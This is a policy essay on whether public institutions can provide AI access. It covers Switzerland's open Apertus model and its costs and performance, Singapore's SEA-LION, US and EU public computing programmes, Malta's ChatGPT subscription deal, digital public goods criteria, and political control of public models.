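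These measures need tax officials who can trace the payments, and many poor countries have too few of them. Governments could also buy shares in AI companies, but they would need the money to do so. Norway built its public wealth fund from oil revenue, which most countries don't have. A Windfall Clause could direct money to people anywhere, but only if a company's profits became large enough and the company kept its promise.

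## Can public institutions provide it? Costs and record so far

Governments can widen access to AI without waiting for a share of its profits. They can build models, buy computing power or pay for subscriptions, and several have tried. "Access" here mostly means using or modifying a model, though the computing programmes offer time on chips instead.

### What Switzerland built, and for how much

In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a general-purpose model. They published its weights, training data, code and methods under a licence that allows commercial use. Sanders and Schneier (2026) call it the most advanced public AI model in the world in *Rewiring Democracy Now*.

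The wider Swiss AI Initiative has a modest cash budget of 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The larger cost is computing time on Alps, a national supercomputer with nearly 11,000 Nvidia chips. The final training run took 6 million chip-hours, or about two months on 4,096 chips. With experiments, the total was perhaps 10 million. Assuming a commercial price of $6 to $10 per chip-hour, Sanders and Schneier estimate the computing cost at $36 million to $100 million. The lower figure excludes the experiments, and including them would raise it to $60 million.

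Apertus was well behind the leading models. Its largest version scored 69.6% on a popular test of general knowledge, against more than 92% for GPT-5. That put it roughly level with the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, estimated that at launch it was about two years behind the best American models (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

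Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. It can interpret images and audio, reason before it answers and take in four times as much text at once. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports that the model improved on nearly every test, but that fully open models still trail those whose developers publish only the weights.

Liip, a digital agency, runs a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. Its *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) compares Apertus with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model. On 20 identical questions, Luna did better on six, Apertus did better on two, and they tied on twelve. The gap was larger with real users, where Liip's scoring software rated 59% of Apertus's answers as good, compared with 87% of Luna's. Even GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, had scored 70% earlier in the year.

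These scores understate how well Apertus can perform, because Liip pairs it with weaker search software and gives it only half as much source text. But Liip shortens the text to save money, since Apertus costs it about four times as much per token as Luna. That price gap is a problem for anyone who hopes a public model will hold down private prices. OpenAI can spread its costs over far more customers, and Luna may also be a smaller model that needs less computing.

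### Downloads and users

Apertus had passed six million downloads by October 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*. One of Meta's small Llama models was getting that many in a month. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer may download a model many times and never use it. The project's community lead reported at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred adapted versions.

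Some of these uses suit a public model well. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate official documents, including its migration office's files on individuals, without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs it in its own newsroom to search years of cantonal parliament debates, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). Liip, however, had not yet used Apertus in client work.

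Advocates reply that Apertus was meant as a foundation for other people's products, not a rival to ChatGPT, so the adapted versions are the best sign of its success. This fairly answers complaints about the number of chatbot users, but Apertus still has to benefit people outside the institutions that built it. In May 2026 the Swiss Science Council's *synergise.strategise.realise* (2026) recorded a perception that the initiative serves the ETH group of institutions more than the country as a whole.

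Ordinary users also need someone to run the model for them. Outside Switzerland, that is mainly the Public AI Inference Utility, the non-profit host described earlier. Public AI offers a version of Apertus 1.5 that people can try without logging in (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). Mozilla and other donors fund the service, and Amazon's cloud company and others donate computing power. Sanders and Schneier report that the service may later turn to advertising, usage fees or premium subscriptions, as private chatbots do. The Public AI Network's definition of public AI requires stable funding, so the model fits the definition better than the service most people would use to reach it.

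### Singapore's cheaper route

AI Singapore, a government programme, has been developing a family of models called SEA-LION since 2023, mainly for South-East Asian languages. In December 2023 the government announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for a national language-model programme built around it. The team trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch. These had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the largest Apertus model.

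More recent versions are mostly adaptations of open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. This saves most of the cost of training and gives users a more capable model. But neither company discloses exactly what data its models were trained on, and either could stop releasing new ones. AI Singapore has also adapted Apertus for one version, because researchers sometimes need to know what data a model was trained on.

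### Public computing power

The United States has focused on computing power for researchers. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot that began a year later is much smaller. It allocates time on existing federal supercomputers and contributions from companies, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. It has supported hundreds of research and teaching projects but does not provide a model for the public.

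California's CalCompute has produced even less so far. SB 53, the 2025 law that revived the plan, gives a consortium until 1 January 2027 to send the legislature a design for the cluster, but the law itself doesn't fund any chips.

The European Union has gone furthest. It already has 19 AI factories, data centres that offer computing time to researchers and companies. According to ChinaTechNews' *EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), the EU invited bids in July 2026 to build seven "gigafactories". It says each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, making it about four times as powerful as the existing centres. The EU plans to use €10 billion of public money to attract €20 billion from private investors. The public money includes matching funds from member states, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan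 (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about €1 billion was firm when bidding opened. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the plan was still for seven sites at about €30 billion.

| Programme | Public money | Computing power | What it offers | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | CHF 20 million for the wider initiative, plus computing time | About 10 million chip-hours for version 1.0 | Fully open models | Public offices, researchers, small firms |
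| SEA-LION | S$70 million for the national programme | Modest, as recent versions adapt existing models | Models for South-East Asian languages | Developers in the region |
| US research resource (pilot) | Far below the proposed $2.6 billion | Federal supercomputers and donated cloud time | Computing time | Researchers and students |
| CalCompute | None for chips in the law itself | None yet | A design, due by January 2027 | None yet |
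| EU gigafactories | €10 billion planned | At least 700,000 chips planned | Computing time | None yet |

Private budgets are far larger. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest about $2 billion a day this year. At that rate they would spend the EU's €10 billion in less than six days, and the highest cost estimate for Apertus in a little over an hour. If each chip in the gigafactories does the work of two or three H100s, the seven sites will have the computing power of 1.4 to 2.1 million H100s in total. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

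Much of the public money also goes to the companies that public AI is supposed to counterbalance. The gigafactories will use American chips. If chips account for half of the cost, chipmakers will receive €15 billion, more than the entire public contribution.

Advocates such as Sieker and colleagues answer that a public body can have some control without owning every layer. A government that owns its chips can decide who uses them, and no cloud company can raise the rent or give a rival priority. This is a good argument for buying chips rather than renting them, but buying doesn't reduce the chipmaker's profit, and another export order could still cut off the next generation. Private investors will supply two-thirds of the money for the gigafactories and will want a return. Unless the contracts reserve computing time for universities, small firms and public services, the sites may work much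 like any other commercial data centre.

### When governments buy subscriptions

Malta has chosen a private product instead. Under the agreement described earlier, citizens who complete a short course get a free year of ChatGPT Plus. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), the offer covers about 575,000 people and the contract terms are secret. At the usual price of $20 a month, subscriptions for all of them would cost $138 million a year, more than the highest estimate of Apertus's computing costs. Malta will probably pay much less, because governments can negotiate discounts and many people won't take the course. If one in ten people took it, the bill at full price would be about $14 million.

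Estonia has a similar arrangement for schools, which started in 2025 with about 20,000 pupils.

Such deals widen access. A Maltese shopkeeper who would never have paid $20 a month gets a model much more capable than Apertus, and the government doesn't have to run any computers. But users can't modify the model or influence its rules. The country also owns nothing when the year is over, whereas a downloaded copy of Apertus keeps working.

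The government's dependence on OpenAI grows as people use ChatGPT. Suppose 50,000 people have spent a year storing their work in it and learning how to use it. If OpenAI then doubles its price, the government must pay or take the service away from 50,000 voters. It would be in a stronger position if it had agreed the renewal price in advance, or given people vouchers to spend with any approved provider. Vouchers would also let a public service compete for the same money. Since Malta's terms are secret, outsiders can't tell how well the government protected itself.

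### Why so few AI systems count as digital public goods

Many countries can afford neither a supercomputer nor a national subscription, so they would gain most from models that others have built and opened. The UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance exists to identify such resources. In a United Nations University assessment, Stinckwich and colleagues examined why the Alliance had recognised so few AI systems. UN ODET's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report* (2026) announced the assessment in June.

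The assessment began with a review of policies and research, followed by interviews with experts from governments, companies, universities, charities and the UN. A survey of 37 specialists then tested whether the interview themes held more widely. Respondents rated "freely accessible", meaning that no permission is needed, as the most important quality, at 4.70 out of 5. "Free of charge" came last at 4.03, but it mattered considerably more to respondents from countries less prepared for AI. Respondents who put more weight on strict open-source rules tended to put less on public benefit.

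Such a small survey of experts is weak evidence about what the public in any country wants. The difference over cost is plausible, however, because someone still has to buy the chips even if a model is openly licensed.

The alliance's standard has nine requirements:

- relevance to the UN's development goals
- an approved open licence
- clear ownership
- no unavoidable dependence on closed products
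- documentation
- a way to extract data that isn't personal
- compliance with privacy and other laws
- use of open standards and good practice
- a design that anticipates and prevents harm

Ordinary software can meet these requirements if its developers publish and document the code. An AI system must also have open weights and open training data. That rules out, for example, an X-ray model trained on patients' records, because the hospital can't publish them. Copyright causes a similar problem for models trained on books and news. Showing that an AI system is safe is also harder, because reviewers can't predict a model's behavior by reading its code. Much of the harm comes later, when somebody adapts the model or uses it for a new purpose.

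The assessment mentions a few tentative approvals of AI systems but no formal recognition. This is now slightly out of date, since the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* lists three AI systems among its 243 goods.

Stinckwich and colleagues recommend treating openness as a matter of degree and allowing supervised access to sensitive data. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, defend the strict rule on behalf of the alliance's secretariat. They argue that the other requirements mean much less if nobody can inspect the training data, though they accept that the rule will exclude some useful systems.

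The strict rule makes sense for a government that wants to be able to rebuild a system without its supplier. A clinic choosing a tool to read X-rays has more reason to ask whether the tool works on local patients. A second label, for systems whose data outsiders can inspect under supervision, would help the clinic without weakening the first label.

Public bodies may find it easier to supply parts of an AI system than a complete one. In October 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance launched a collection of public goods for AI, whose first entries included language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models. Ordinary software supplied as a public good has also reached poor countries. The Alliance found 244 active deployments of 18 such products across 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low-income and lower-middle-income countries.

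### Does a public model have to match the frontier?

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says in the CSCS announcement that the project aims to provide trustworthy AI for others to build on, not to compete with private frontier models. Ticino's migration office, for example, needs accurate translation and privacy, but it doesn't need a model that can prove theorems. In the OpenRouter data, translators generally choose much weaker models than programmers do.

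If a modest model is enough, though, a government could host one that a company has already published. This would cost less than training its own, and the model would usually be better. Antoine Bosselut, another of Apertus's leaders, argues in the Swissinfo article that foreign developers could cut Switzerland off overnight. The American export order of June 2026 shows that the risk is real. But a copy of Alibaba's Qwen on a Swiss computer would protect against it as well as Apertus does, so the risk is mainly a reason to have chips and skilled staff at home.

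The better reasons to train a model are that officials and researchers can know what went into it, that the country keeps people who can train one, and that new models will still be published if companies stop publishing theirs. For Switzerland, $100 million is about $11 per resident, which seems a reasonable price for this insurance, though a poorer country might do better to contribute to someone else's model.

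A model two years behind is inadequate for some purposes. It won't help a hospital find the software flaws that attackers can find with a newer model, or hold down prices for the most demanding work. Sieker and colleagues' goal of a fully open model that stays close to the best proprietary ones is still a long way off.

Advocates mainly propose that countries pool their money. Public AI promotes an "Airbus for AI", a frontier laboratory that would combine existing national laboratories and companies. This is more realistic than dozens of separate national models, but the comparison with OpenAI suggests that a joint laboratory would need most of the gigafactories' capacity, leaving little for other users.

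Apertus can be published in full partly because it is not capable enough to be very dangerous. If a public laboratory built a model as good at hacking as Mythos, publishing the weights would give attackers the model too. The laboratory might have to keep its best model closed and vet its users, as Anthropic does. Citizens could still have a say in the rules through their governments, but they would lose the freedom to inspect and modify the model.

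### Who decides what a public model says

A government that pays for a model may want to influence its answers. If it disliked how the model described a past war or a current minister, it could order the developers to retrain the model or pressure them by threatening to cut their budget. The risk would be greatest if most citizens, schools and public offices relied on the same model.

Private ownership does not reliably protect AI models from political pressure. Chinese rules require AI services, including those run by private companies, to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet a test of "ideological neutrality", which gives companies that sell to the government a reason to adjust their models. A government that owns a model can adjust it more directly, because it doesn't have to pass a law or write a contract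 that outsiders can read.

The Apertus team has tried to make its choices visible. It wrote a charter of eleven articles on matters such as privacy and human agency, then trained the first version to follow it. The model answered questions on controversial subjects, Alibaba's Qwen model scored each answer against the charter, and training rewarded high scores. A Chinese company's product therefore partly determined what counted as fitting Swiss values. The team also surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with 97% of the charter's principles. But people readily agree with broad principles, and their agreement is weak evidence of how they would want the model to answer a question about immigration or abortion.

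Advocates see openness as the main safeguard. Because the Apertus team publishes its data, charter and intermediate versions, outsiders can compare releases and look for a political shift. If they find one, they can keep using the old version. This protects the published model better than the hosted service, whose operator can add hidden instructions or filters without changing the weights. Openness also doesn't prevent bias. Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems.

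The scientists who run Apertus deliberately keep their distance from politicians. This makes it harder for ministers to interfere, but it also leaves voters with little influence over a model they pay for. Sanders and Schneier think a full version of public AI would be subject to political oversight, as a public water or electricity company is. A model that answers questions about politics has more in common with a public broadcaster than with a utility. Many countries fund their public broadcasters for several years at a time and give them boards that ministers can't easily dismiss, while parliament sets their general duties. The same arrangement could let elected representatives decide whom a public model must serve and what it may cost, without letting them edit its answers.
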